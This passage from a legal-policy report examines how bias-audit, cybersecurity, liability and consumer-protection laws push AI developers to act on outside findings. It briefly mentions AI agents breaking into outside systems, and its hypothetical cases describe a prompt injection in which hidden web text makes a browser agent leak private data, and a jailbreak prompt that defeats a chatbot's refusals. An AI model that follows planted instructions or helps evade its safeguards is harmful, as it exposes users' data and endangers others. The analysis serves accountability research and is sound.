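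New York City's law applies only to employers and employment agencies. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that most employers lease their tools from vendors, which may be based outside the city's jurisdiction. The employer must therefore arrange an audit of software that it usually cannot inspect.

New York City's law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different obligations. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool is covered, and candidates have no formal way to challenge that decision.

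### HIRING and the impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. For HIRING, the calculation is:

| Group | CVs | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More selected | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Less selected | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 |

Under the "four-fifths rule" in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is generally treated as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have to select at least 40 CVs from the second group to reach 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) stress in *Auditing the Audits* that this is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination. The rule also ignores sample size. If the tool had selected three of ten CVs from one group and five of ten from the other, the ratio would still be 0.6, but chance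 alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time.

If the employer's annual audit finds the 0.6 ratio, the employer must post the figure and notify candidates, but can then keep using the tool. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not require anyone to fix the tool. It places no duties on the vendor, although in the EU the vendor would have to correct a system that broke the AI Act's rules once those rules apply. If only a university team has the result, the employer does not have to respond to the team or bring its next audit forward.

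The audit might also miss the disparity, because auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the employer in HIRING supplied data on 100 applicants from each group, and other employers supplied data on 900 from each and selected half of each group. The combined selection rates would be 48% and 50%, so the published ratio would be 0.96, even though the employer's own ratio was 0.6.

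When a tool scores candidates, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, so it can miss disparities among the top scorers. For example, if 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 52 from the first and 48 from the second score above the median, the ratio is 0.92, which suggests little disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, with 15 from the first group and five from the second, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

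Missing demographic data can make an audit's result almost meaningless. Suppose the employer in HIRING had another 50 applicants of unknown ethnicity, all from the less selected group. That group's selection rate would be 20% if the tool rejected all 50 and 53% if it selected them all, so its impact ratio could be anything from 0.4 to 1.07. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of published audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Under the same worst-case assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in real audits could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

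### How many employers published audits

In late 2023, a group of 155 Cornell University students searched for bias audits as job seekers would. Wright and colleagues drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships, and the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Through these searches and a follow-up survey, the students and researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

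The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the definition. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city, an effect of the law that a count of posted audits would miss.

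Gerchick and colleagues later searched for every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. They found 116, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This figure isn't comparable to the Cornell study's finding of only nine such ratios among 386, because an audit reports many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. Some audits had little value as evidence, including a few that used applicant scores from a random number generator, which reveal nothing about how the tool treats real people.

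### The Comptroller's review and the city's new commissioner

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with test questions about hiring tools, 75% of the calls did not reach the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

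The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had used publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union to identify the companies, but it did not examine them closely enough.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, citing limited resources, and would not commit to investigating all the potential violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

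The department has since become stronger. Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has more money and staff and a new research division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* said his AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws. More enforcement should lead to more and better audits, though not to repairs of the audited tools.

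### How anti-discrimination law can reach the tool

Ordinary employment law can do more. An employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if it did not mean to discriminate, and a court can order it to change the practice. A rejected applicant must first prove the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory method that would have worked.

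A published ratio of 0.6 would help the applicant with the first step. The employer might reply that one group had weaker qualifications, but the university team's results would help rebut this because its CVs were matched. The team could not bring the case itself unless the tool had rejected one of its members for a real job.

Applicants may have to bring these cases without much federal help. In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, the legal term for this kind of unintended discrimination. Applicants may also be able to sue under state law. When someone sues under Colorado's anti-discrimination law, the state's new law will divide responsibility between the developer and the deployer according to their fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended and the tool materially influenced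 the decision. Vendors may also face claims under negligence or consumer protection law.

The threat of a lawsuit gives employers a reason to fix a biased tool, but also to hide the audit. Wright and colleagues calculate that breaking Local Law 144 every day for a year could cost up to $547,500, while a discrimination case could cost much more. An employer's lawyers might therefore advise against publishing the audit. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and never posted it. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that posted ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups and then removed the report. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not reply to their inquiry.

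## Security flaws under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) deals only with security, but it is much stricter than New York City's bias law, which lets an employer keep using a hiring tool after a bad audit. From 11 December 2027, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU must give people a way to report security flaws and fix those flaws without delay, even if an outsider found them. Of the laws that might apply to an AI developer, this one comes closest to a general duty to act on outside findings. However, it doesn't cover chatbots that people use only through a website, and many faults that outsiders find in AI systems are probably not security flaws.

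### What the manufacturer has to do

The Act places its main duties on the "manufacturer", the company that markets a product under its own name. An AI developer that offers its own chatbot app is a manufacturer, even if the app is free. Article 13 and Part II of Annex I require it to:

- publish a contact address for reports of vulnerabilities, the Act's word for security flaws;
- adopt and enforce a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which sets out how it handles those reports;
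- "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", in relation to the risks they pose;
- send users security updates, normally free of charge, and tell them what they need to do;
- publish details of each vulnerability once an update is available.

These duties last for the product's support period, which must be at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

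The manufacturer must have procedures for fixing potential vulnerabilities "reported from internal or external sources". An outsider's report therefore counts, whereas Article 20 of the AI Act leaves that question open.

The Act does not give someone who reports a flaw a right to a reply. But a manufacturer has to enforce its own disclosure policy, so one that promises in its policy to answer within seven days would arguably break the law by ignoring a report. A manufacturer could avoid this risk by promising nothing about replies.

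### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the security industry's usual compromise between secrecy and publicity. If a researcher publishes a flaw immediately, criminals can use it before a fix exists. If the researcher never publishes it, the company has less reason to fix it. The usual procedure is:

1. The researcher privately sends the company a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it.
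2. The company confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is and develops a fix.
3. Both sides keep the details private in the meantime, usually for about 90 days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*.
4. The company releases the fix, and the researcher and the company publish what they know.

A researcher who distrusts the company or wants to stay anonymous can report a flaw through a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), a public body that passes on reports and can mediate.

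The Act requires manufacturers to have a disclosure policy, but it sets no date by which a flaw must become public. The manufacturer's duty to publish begins only when an update is available, so a company that never fixes a flaw may never have to disclose it. Researchers' freedom to publish therefore remains an important source of pressure on manufacturers. The Act doesn't fully protect that freedom, since it only encourages EU countries to shield security researchers from prosecution and lawsuits.

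### Reports on flaws that attackers are already using

Article 14 has applied since 11 September 2026, 15 months before the main duties. It requires manufacturers to report two kinds of event to their national CSIRT and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. One is an "actively exploited vulnerability", which means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw in someone's system without permission. The other is a severe security incident, such as an attacker slipping malicious code into a company's software updates. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these deadlines:

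| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | One month after the fuller notification |

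The manufacturer must also warn affected users. If it has no remedy for an exploited flaw, the final report is never due, but the CSIRT can ask for progress reports.

A researcher's test does not trigger these reports. The Act's recitals say that manufacturers should not have to notify the authorities of vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing. The finding may still help the company recognise a later attack that uses the same flaw.

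There is little public evidence of how the first three months have gone. The online system for filing reports was running by mid-September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). The reports themselves are confidential. ENISA's first report on trends and the European Commission's review of the system are due by September 2028, so outsiders may have to wait until then for reliable figures.

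Enforcement may also be weak at first. Article 14 took effect early, but the articles on fines and market surveillance did not. Read literally, the Act gives authorities no power to fine a company for a missed report until December 2027.

### Apps, devices, open-weight models and websites

The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It also covers the manufacturer's own remote computing if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. A chatbot app on a phone cannot answer questions without the developer's servers, so the Act covers both the app and the processing those servers do to answer.

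| AI product | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot app that the user installs | Yes |
| Smart speaker or talking toy | Yes |
| Browser or browser extension with an AI agent | Yes |
| Chatbot that people use only through a website | No, unless it supports a covered product |
| Open-weight model, which anyone can download | Depends on the licence, the developer's business and the meaning of "software" |

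The law firm Addleshaw Goddard bases its distinction between installed apps and websites on guidance the European Commission published in July 2026. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects national authorities to rely on it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

Many people can reach the same chatbot model through an app or a website, but only the app is clearly a product under the Act. A researcher who finds a flaw on the website should therefore check whether it also affects the app. If both use the same servers, a fix for app users will often protect website users too.

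The Act is less helpful when an app uses a model that another company runs. The recitals exclude cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, so the model's developer might have no duty under the Act to repair the model, though the app's maker would still have to secure its own product.

The developer of an open-weight model could argue that the weights alone are not software, because the Act defines software as something that "consists of computer code" and weights are numbers, not instructions. The argument is weaker if the developer publishes the weights together with the code that runs them, since nobody can use one without the other.

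The second question is whether the developer supplies the model commercially. The Act generally exempts free and open-source software that its developer does not make money from. To qualify, the software must have openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. A model whose licence prohibits certain uses probably doesn't meet this test, so offering it free of charge would not automatically exempt it. A non-profit such as Ai2 has a better claim to the exemption. Whether or not the model is exempt, a company that builds it into its own commercial product must handle vulnerabilities in the whole product, including the model.

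The main duties apply to older products only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after 11 December 2027, but the Article 14 reporting duties already apply to them. A security update does not normally count as a substantial modification, so companies can fix an old product without bringing it under the main duties. This is better drafted than the AI Act's exemption for older systems, which could discourage large repairs. Adding a feature that increases the security risk can count as a substantial modification, and a likely example is giving an old chatbot app the ability to read and send email.

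### Whether EMAIL, WEAPONS and VOTING are vulnerabilities

Article 3 defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that "can be exploited by a cyber threat". It takes the meaning of "cyber threat" from the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act, which defines it as any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm network and information systems, their users and other people.

EMAIL very probably qualifies. An attacker plants text on a web page, the agent follows it, and the user loses control of private data. The Act's security requirements include protecting the confidentiality of data, and protecting commands from manipulation that the user has not authorised. The definition also covers a "susceptibility", which describes an agent that cannot distinguish its user's instructions from an attacker's. This answers a developer who might object that the code contains no error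 because the model followed instructions, as it was built to do. The recitals on high-risk AI systems also mention "adversarial attacks" as an AI-specific vulnerability.

WEAPONS is harder, and the definition allows two readings:

- On the broad reading, the model's refusals are a safeguard, the prompt defeats them, and the answers could help someone hurt other people. The prompt therefore exploits a weakness in a way that harms "other people".
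- On the narrow reading, a cyber threat has to endanger computer systems or data. The person who types the prompt is an authorised user, and the answers don't expose anyone's data or damage any system.

The narrow reading is more convincing because the Act, according to its recitals, addresses cybersecurity risks "in a targeted manner" and leaves other safety risks to other laws. The answer would change if the same prompt made an agent open another person's files, because the prompt would then break the product's security.

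VOTING does not qualify, because the chatbot gives false instructions without an attacker exploiting it. It might qualify if someone had corrupted the model's training data to mislead Spanish speakers, since the recitals also list data poisoning as an AI-specific vulnerability. HIRING does not qualify either, however large the disparity, because it also involves no attacker.

### EMAIL from the first report to a recall

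Suppose the agent in EMAIL is part of a browser first sold in January 2028, and a researcher sends the hidden text to the developer's published address. The developer must find a remedy without delay. It could make the agent ask the user before sending anything, or stop the agent from reading text that a person cannot see. Blocking only the researcher's exact wording would hardly be enough.

It may be impossible to block every planted instruction, but the Act requires new products, where applicable, to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Read strictly, that could prevent companies from selling any agent with a weakness they cannot completely remove. Authorities will more likely accept measures that make an attack difficult and limit the damage, because the Act bases its security requirements on a risk assessment. But a developer that launched a new browser with the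 researcher's attack still working would struggle to show that it had complied.

If criminals then put the same text on real web pages and the developer learned of this at 9 a.m. on a Monday, it would have to send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If a remedy became available on 1 March, the final report would be due by 15 March.

If the developer ignored the report, the researcher could take the evidence to a CSIRT, to ENISA or to the national market surveillance authority. The CSIRT can deal with companies' mandatory reports first, but Article 54 requires the market surveillance authority to evaluate a product if it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the product presents a significant cybersecurity risk. If the product breaks the rules, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. By contrast, the Commission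 "may" use its powers when the AI Act's scientific panel warns it about a dangerous model.

The researcher still cannot demand a decision, and the authority judges for itself whether its reasons are sufficient. But once it accepts that the risk is significant, it cannot simply drop the case. A company that breaches the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Consumer organisations can also bring collective lawsuits over violations that may harm consumers.

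### When reports outrun repairs

Companies can meet a duty to fix every reported flaw only if they can keep up with the reports, and AI has made this much harder. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model searched more than 1,000 open-source software projects for flaws. Anthropic was the outsider here, reporting flaws in ordinary software, but AI developers could face similar numbers of reports.

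By May 2026 the model had found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic and six security firms had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed more than 90%. The Next Web reported that the projects' maintainers had patched only 97 of the confirmed flaws, or about 6%, so false alarms do not explain the backlog. Anthropic acknowledged that finding flaws was easier than fixing them.

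The share has probably risen since then, because some maintainers had only just received their reports, but it is hard to say by how much. VulnCheck, a security firm, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws after five months and found many discrepancies. The ledger also covered only a small fraction of the flaws the model had found.

Large companies seem to cope better. Anthropic says that a recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. A legal duty could push other companies to hire more engineers, but it would do much less to help volunteers who maintain projects.

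The Act deals with priorities only in general terms. A manufacturer must act "without delay", but "in relation to the risks", which depend on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. Suppose a company receives 300 valid reports and can fix 20 flaws a week. If 15 of the flaws are serious, it can fix those in the first week, but it will need 15 weeks to fix all 300. The Act lets it start with the serious flaws, but doesn't specify whether 15 weeks is too long for the last one. Technical standards may eventually make this clearer. The first European standard supporting the Act appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

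The Act puts most of the burden for open-source software on the companies that profit from it. Volunteers who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the Act. An organisation that supports a project over the long term, which the Act calls a "steward", must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but cannot be fined. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must fix it in its own product, tell the maintainer, and share any fix it has written.

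This division is sensible because the manufacturer has customers and revenue, while the maintainer may have neither. It could also reduce the backlog if companies send maintainers working fixes. But if 50 companies use the same component, one maintainer could receive 50 reports of the same flaw and several incompatible fixes.

### Extending the duty to bias and safety flaws

Lawmakers could apply the same approach to findings like VOTING, HIRING and WEAPONS. Developers would have to publish a contact address, examine outside reports and reduce confirmed problems in proportion to the risk. The strongest reason to do this is that the harm is the same whether or not an attacker caused it. For example, a voter can miss an election because of a chatbot's mistake or a hacker's deception. Developers could not object that no model is free of errors, because a risk-based duty doesn't require perfection.

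The main objection is that these faults are harder to confirm. In VOTING, the chatbot answers correctly in 70 of 100 Spanish trials, so a developer who tried three times would see no error about a third of the time and might wrongly reject the report. The fault in HIRING may depend on the employer's settings as well as the tool.

It is also harder to tell when the developer has fixed these problems. Suppose the developer retrains the chatbot and then finds five errors in 100 Spanish trials, the same rate as in English. The true error rate could still be from about 2% to 11%. With 50 errors in 1,000 trials, the range narrows to between about 3.7% and 6.5%. The problem could also return in the next version of the model. People may also disagree about what counts as fixing bias, because a change that equalises selection rates can make the tool less equal by another measure.

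A broader duty would also attract more reports, including complaints about political opinions that no technical test can settle, and handling them could delay work on dangerous flaws.

These objections are good reasons to define the duty carefully, but not to let developers ignore the evidence. A law could require outsiders to show a repeatable pattern, and developers to investigate it, set a measurable target and test every new version against that target. WEAPONS would fit such a law most easily, because a tester can try the prompt and its variants again after the repair. For bias, the law would also have to specify which measure of fairness to use.

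The rules on secrecy would also need to change. Keeping the prompt in WEAPONS private for 90 days gives the developer time to block it before more people can misuse it. The same delay for HIRING mainly protects the vendor, while employers keep rejecting applicants with a tool they don't know is biased. For findings like HIRING, the developer should have to warn its customers as soon as it confirms the problem, even if a repair will take months.

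## Liability and consumer protection law after a developer has been warned

Laws that aren't specific to AI can also make a developer pay attention to an outside finding. If a developer ignores a credible warning about a fault that later injures someone, the injured person can use the warning as evidence in court. If a developer advertises a product as safe while holding evidence that it isn't, a regulator can sue the developer for deception. Neither kind of law requires the developer to reply to the person who sent the warning.

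### How a warning becomes evidence of negligence

Torts are civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. To win a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the developer owed a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused an injury the law compensates.

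According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, courts decide what care was reasonable by considering how foreseeable the risk was, how grave the harm could be and how burdensome the safeguards would have been. A warning mainly affects foreseeability. Suppose a chatbot sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of a common drug, and a filter to prevent this would cost $100,000. Before any report, the developer might reasonably put the chance of a poisoning that year at 1 in 10,000. If a poisoning would cause $5 million in harm, the expected loss is $500, so going without the filter looks reasonable. Then a researcher shows that the error is common, and the realistic estimate rises to 1 in 20. The expected loss is now $250,000, and a refusal to buy the filter becomes hard to defend. Juries weigh the same factors, though they rarely calculate them this way.

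To support a claim, the warning must concern much the same danger that caused the injury. A report about drug doses, for example, would be of little use in a case about a later suicide. The injured person must also show that a reasonable response to the warning would have prevented the harm.

A developer cannot avoid liability merely by showing that its competitors also ignore such reports. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that US courts judge negligence by reasonable practice and not merely by common practice, so voluntary standards such as NIST's framework for managing AI risk can carry legal weight. A developer's disclosure policy could also count against it with a jury if, for example, the policy promises to investigate reports within a week and nobody opened the one in question.

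### Warning customers and recalling products

A developer may learn of a danger only after it has sold the product. The American Law Institute's Restatement of product liability law, a summary that many US courts follow, says that a seller must then warn people if a reasonable seller would do so. Four conditions have to be met:

- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
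- The seller can identify the people who need the warning, and they probably don't know of the risk.
- The warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The developer of a chatbot with user accounts can meet the second and third conditions much more easily than a lawnmower manufacturer, because it can show every user a message. The developer of a model that anyone can download may not know who has a copy.

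The Restatement's duty to recall is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if an official order under a statute or regulation required the recall, or if the seller began a recall voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. The reasoning is that recalls are very expensive and that agencies are better placed than juries to decide when one is worthwhile. Sellers might also hesitate to improve their products if each improvement could oblige them to recall the old version. California is an important exception, since its standard jury instructions allow a claim that a manufacturer negligently failed to recall or retrofit a product.

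This limit probably matters less for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers than for a model that users download. The developer supplies the chatbot service each day, so an injured user can argue that continuing to supply it was careless, without asking for a recall.

It is also unclear whether these rules cover AI models, because they apply to products and a court might classify software as a service. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled the question. Even if a model is a product, product liability may not cover injuries it causes during the developer's internal use or after its weights are stolen. Ordinary negligence could still apply in those cases.

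### Injuries that negligence law leaves out

The general duty of care protects people mainly against physical injury and damage to property. It covers purely economic loss or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives two examples in which the developer was careless and the victim would still have no negligence claim. In one, an AI sales agent defrauds a customer. In the other, a chatbot talks to a child in a highly sexualised way and causes severe distress.

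He proposes that courts extend the duty of care to AI agents whose actions would be torts or crimes if a person did them. This would cover both of his examples, but probably not an honest-looking mistake, such as a wrong date or a miscalculated tax bill, because a person who makes such a mistake usually has not committed a tort or a crime.

He also proposes letting a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone when it clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a child's suicide. Victims in such extreme cases can probably find other evidence of carelessness, but the cost of finding it lowers the settlement they can expect and may deter them from suing. An outside finding can reduce that cost. If a university team has already documented the fault and kept its email to the developer, the victim's lawyers have a much better idea of what evidence to ask for.

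### Two cases about warnings that came before the harm

In April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in California over her ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. She alleges that OpenAI deactivated his account in 2025, then decided this was a mistake and restored it, although his chats named people he was targeting. On 13 November 2025 she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, in which she identified him as her stalker and said he was using ChatGPT to write clinical-looking psychological reports that humiliated her. Police later arrested him, and he faced four felony charges.

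Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that Doe's claims include negligence, design defect and failure to warn. She wants punitive damages and an injunction that would, among other things, stop ChatGPT from providing therapy. Her notice to OpenAI is stronger evidence of foreseeability than most research findings, because it identified both the dangerous person and the person at risk, whereas a study might show only that some unknown users could come to harm.

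She obtained one binding court order within days. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until 6 May. But OpenAI had already suspended it, and the order didn't require any change to the model. As of early December 2026, published accounts report no ruling on OpenAI's liability to her.

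The second group of cases concerns what OpenAI learned from its own systems. In April, families of victims of the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco, alleging negligence and a dangerously defective product (Michigan Public, 2026). According to one suit, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" in June 2025, eight months before the attack (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OPB also reported further suits in September.

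The families' evidence of notice looks strong, but their claim that OpenAI should have told the authorities is harder to support. US law doesn't generally require anyone to warn of another person's violence without a special relationship, such as between a therapist and a patient. The families can also argue that ChatGPT itself increased the danger, which would avoid some of this difficulty. OpenAI has raised similar objections in a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it had no way of knowing about the attack in advance and owed no one a warning that might have stopped it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

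Other chatbot cases are moving slowly. Many of the California suits against OpenAI are now being handled together as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge has also let a separate suit go ahead, but he decided only that a similar state case was no reason to stop it.

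The best-known earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, survived a motion to dismiss in 2025, and the companies agreed to settle it in January 2026. A settlement can compensate a family and may frighten other developers, but it produces no ruling on what a developer must do after being warned.

### When a claim about safety becomes deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Companies also need a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them, so a developer that keeps advertising "accurate in every language" after receiving the results of VOTING would take a considerable risk.

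The FTC used this power against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In its April 2025 complaint, the agency said the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text in independent testing, little better than chance. The final order, issued in August, bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products without reliable evidence. It also requires the company to email customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance.

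Breaking these terms can lead to civil penalties. But they restrict what Workado says about its detector, so it could comply by dropping the 98% figure without improving the detector. The FTC can also lift an order, as it did in December 2025 for Rytr, an AI writing service.

A company that makes no specific claims is harder to accuse of deception. The FTC's power over unfair practices doesn't depend on advertising, but the agency must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act.

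### What state attorneys general have demanded

State attorneys general enforce similar laws. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. They asked the companies to allow independent audits, and to let outside groups test models before release and publish the results without the company's approval. These requests came closer to what researchers want than anything in the state frontier laws. The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026. There was no penalty for ignoring the letter itself, but a company that declined risked a lawsuit under existing law.

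On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI separately, accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety. The states say that whistleblowers and internal watchdogs had warned the company about dangers it failed to reduce effectively, and that users can easily get round some of its safeguards (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A tester's report about a weak safeguard could support both points by showing that the weakness existed and that OpenAI knew about it.

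Florida sued in June, and its attorney general has asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The order, which so far is only a request, would be an unusually strong remedy.

A company's voluntary changes can be lost if it goes bankrupt. Character.AI restricted children's access to some of its chatbot features, then its parent company went bankrupt. In October, 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that a buyer could reverse the restrictions (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). By late November, they were opposing a planned auction that included the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI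 Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). Bankruptcy also weakens the position of injured users, because a company without money has little reason to fear a damages award.

A consent judgment, a settlement that a court turns into an order, is much firmer. In August 2026, 51 attorneys general proposed one with Meta that would require changes to Instagram and Facebook as well as a payment. The deal needed court approval (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). It concerns social media, but the states suing OpenAI rely on many of the same arguments and could seek a similar result.

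California also lets private parties sue over unfair business practices. In November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI under that law after AI agents broke into outside systems. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order, not compensation. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court has accepted that an organisation can meet this test by spending staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, but researchers who only paid for an experiment would probably struggle to meet it.

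### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. The new Directive imposes strict liability, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Software, including AI systems that people use through the cloud, now counts as a product under the Directive. The Directive therefore covers a chatbot on a website even if the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't. A company whose model forms part of someone else's product can be liable as the maker of a defective component. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity.

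Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Normally, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a missing software update that was necessary for safety and within its control. For example, a developer might sell an AI agent in January 2027 and learn in March that attackers have a new way to make it delete files. If the developer could send out a fix but doesn't, and an attacker destroys a customer's photographs in June, the developer can't defend itself by showing that the agent was safe in January. The Directive leaves it to laws such as the Cyber Resilience Act to require updates, but it makes the manufacturer liable if their absence causes damage.

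The Directive also requires courts to order a company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets, once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, although the company can try to rebut this. A published outside finding could make a claim plausible enough for the claimant to obtain the developer's test records and any earlier warnings.

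Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Covered | Not enough for a claim |
|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Purely economic loss |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Distress without a recognised condition |
| Damage to property, except the product itself and property used only for work | Discrimination |
| Destruction or corruption of data not used for work | A breach of privacy |

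Someone who suffers covered damage can recover the resulting financial losses. The excluded harms may support claims under other laws. For instance, a person whose private data leaks can seek compensation under EU data protection law. The European Commission proposed a companion law to make fault-based claims against AI companies easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims still depend on each country's own rules.

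### Whether liability rewards ignorance

If a warning can help someone sue a developer, the developer may prefer not to receive it. It could ban testing in its terms of service, leave its safety inbox unread or avoid studying a suspicious result. Ramakrishnan thinks the threat of liability will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. He finds this especially worrying because society depends on those same companies to discover such risks.

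Negligence law covers dangers a company should have known about, as well as those it did know about. Reasonable care can include reasonable testing, so a developer that never checked for an obvious danger can be as liable as one that checked and ignored the result. A jury may even judge a developer more harshly for leaving reports unread than for examining a report and honestly misjudging it.

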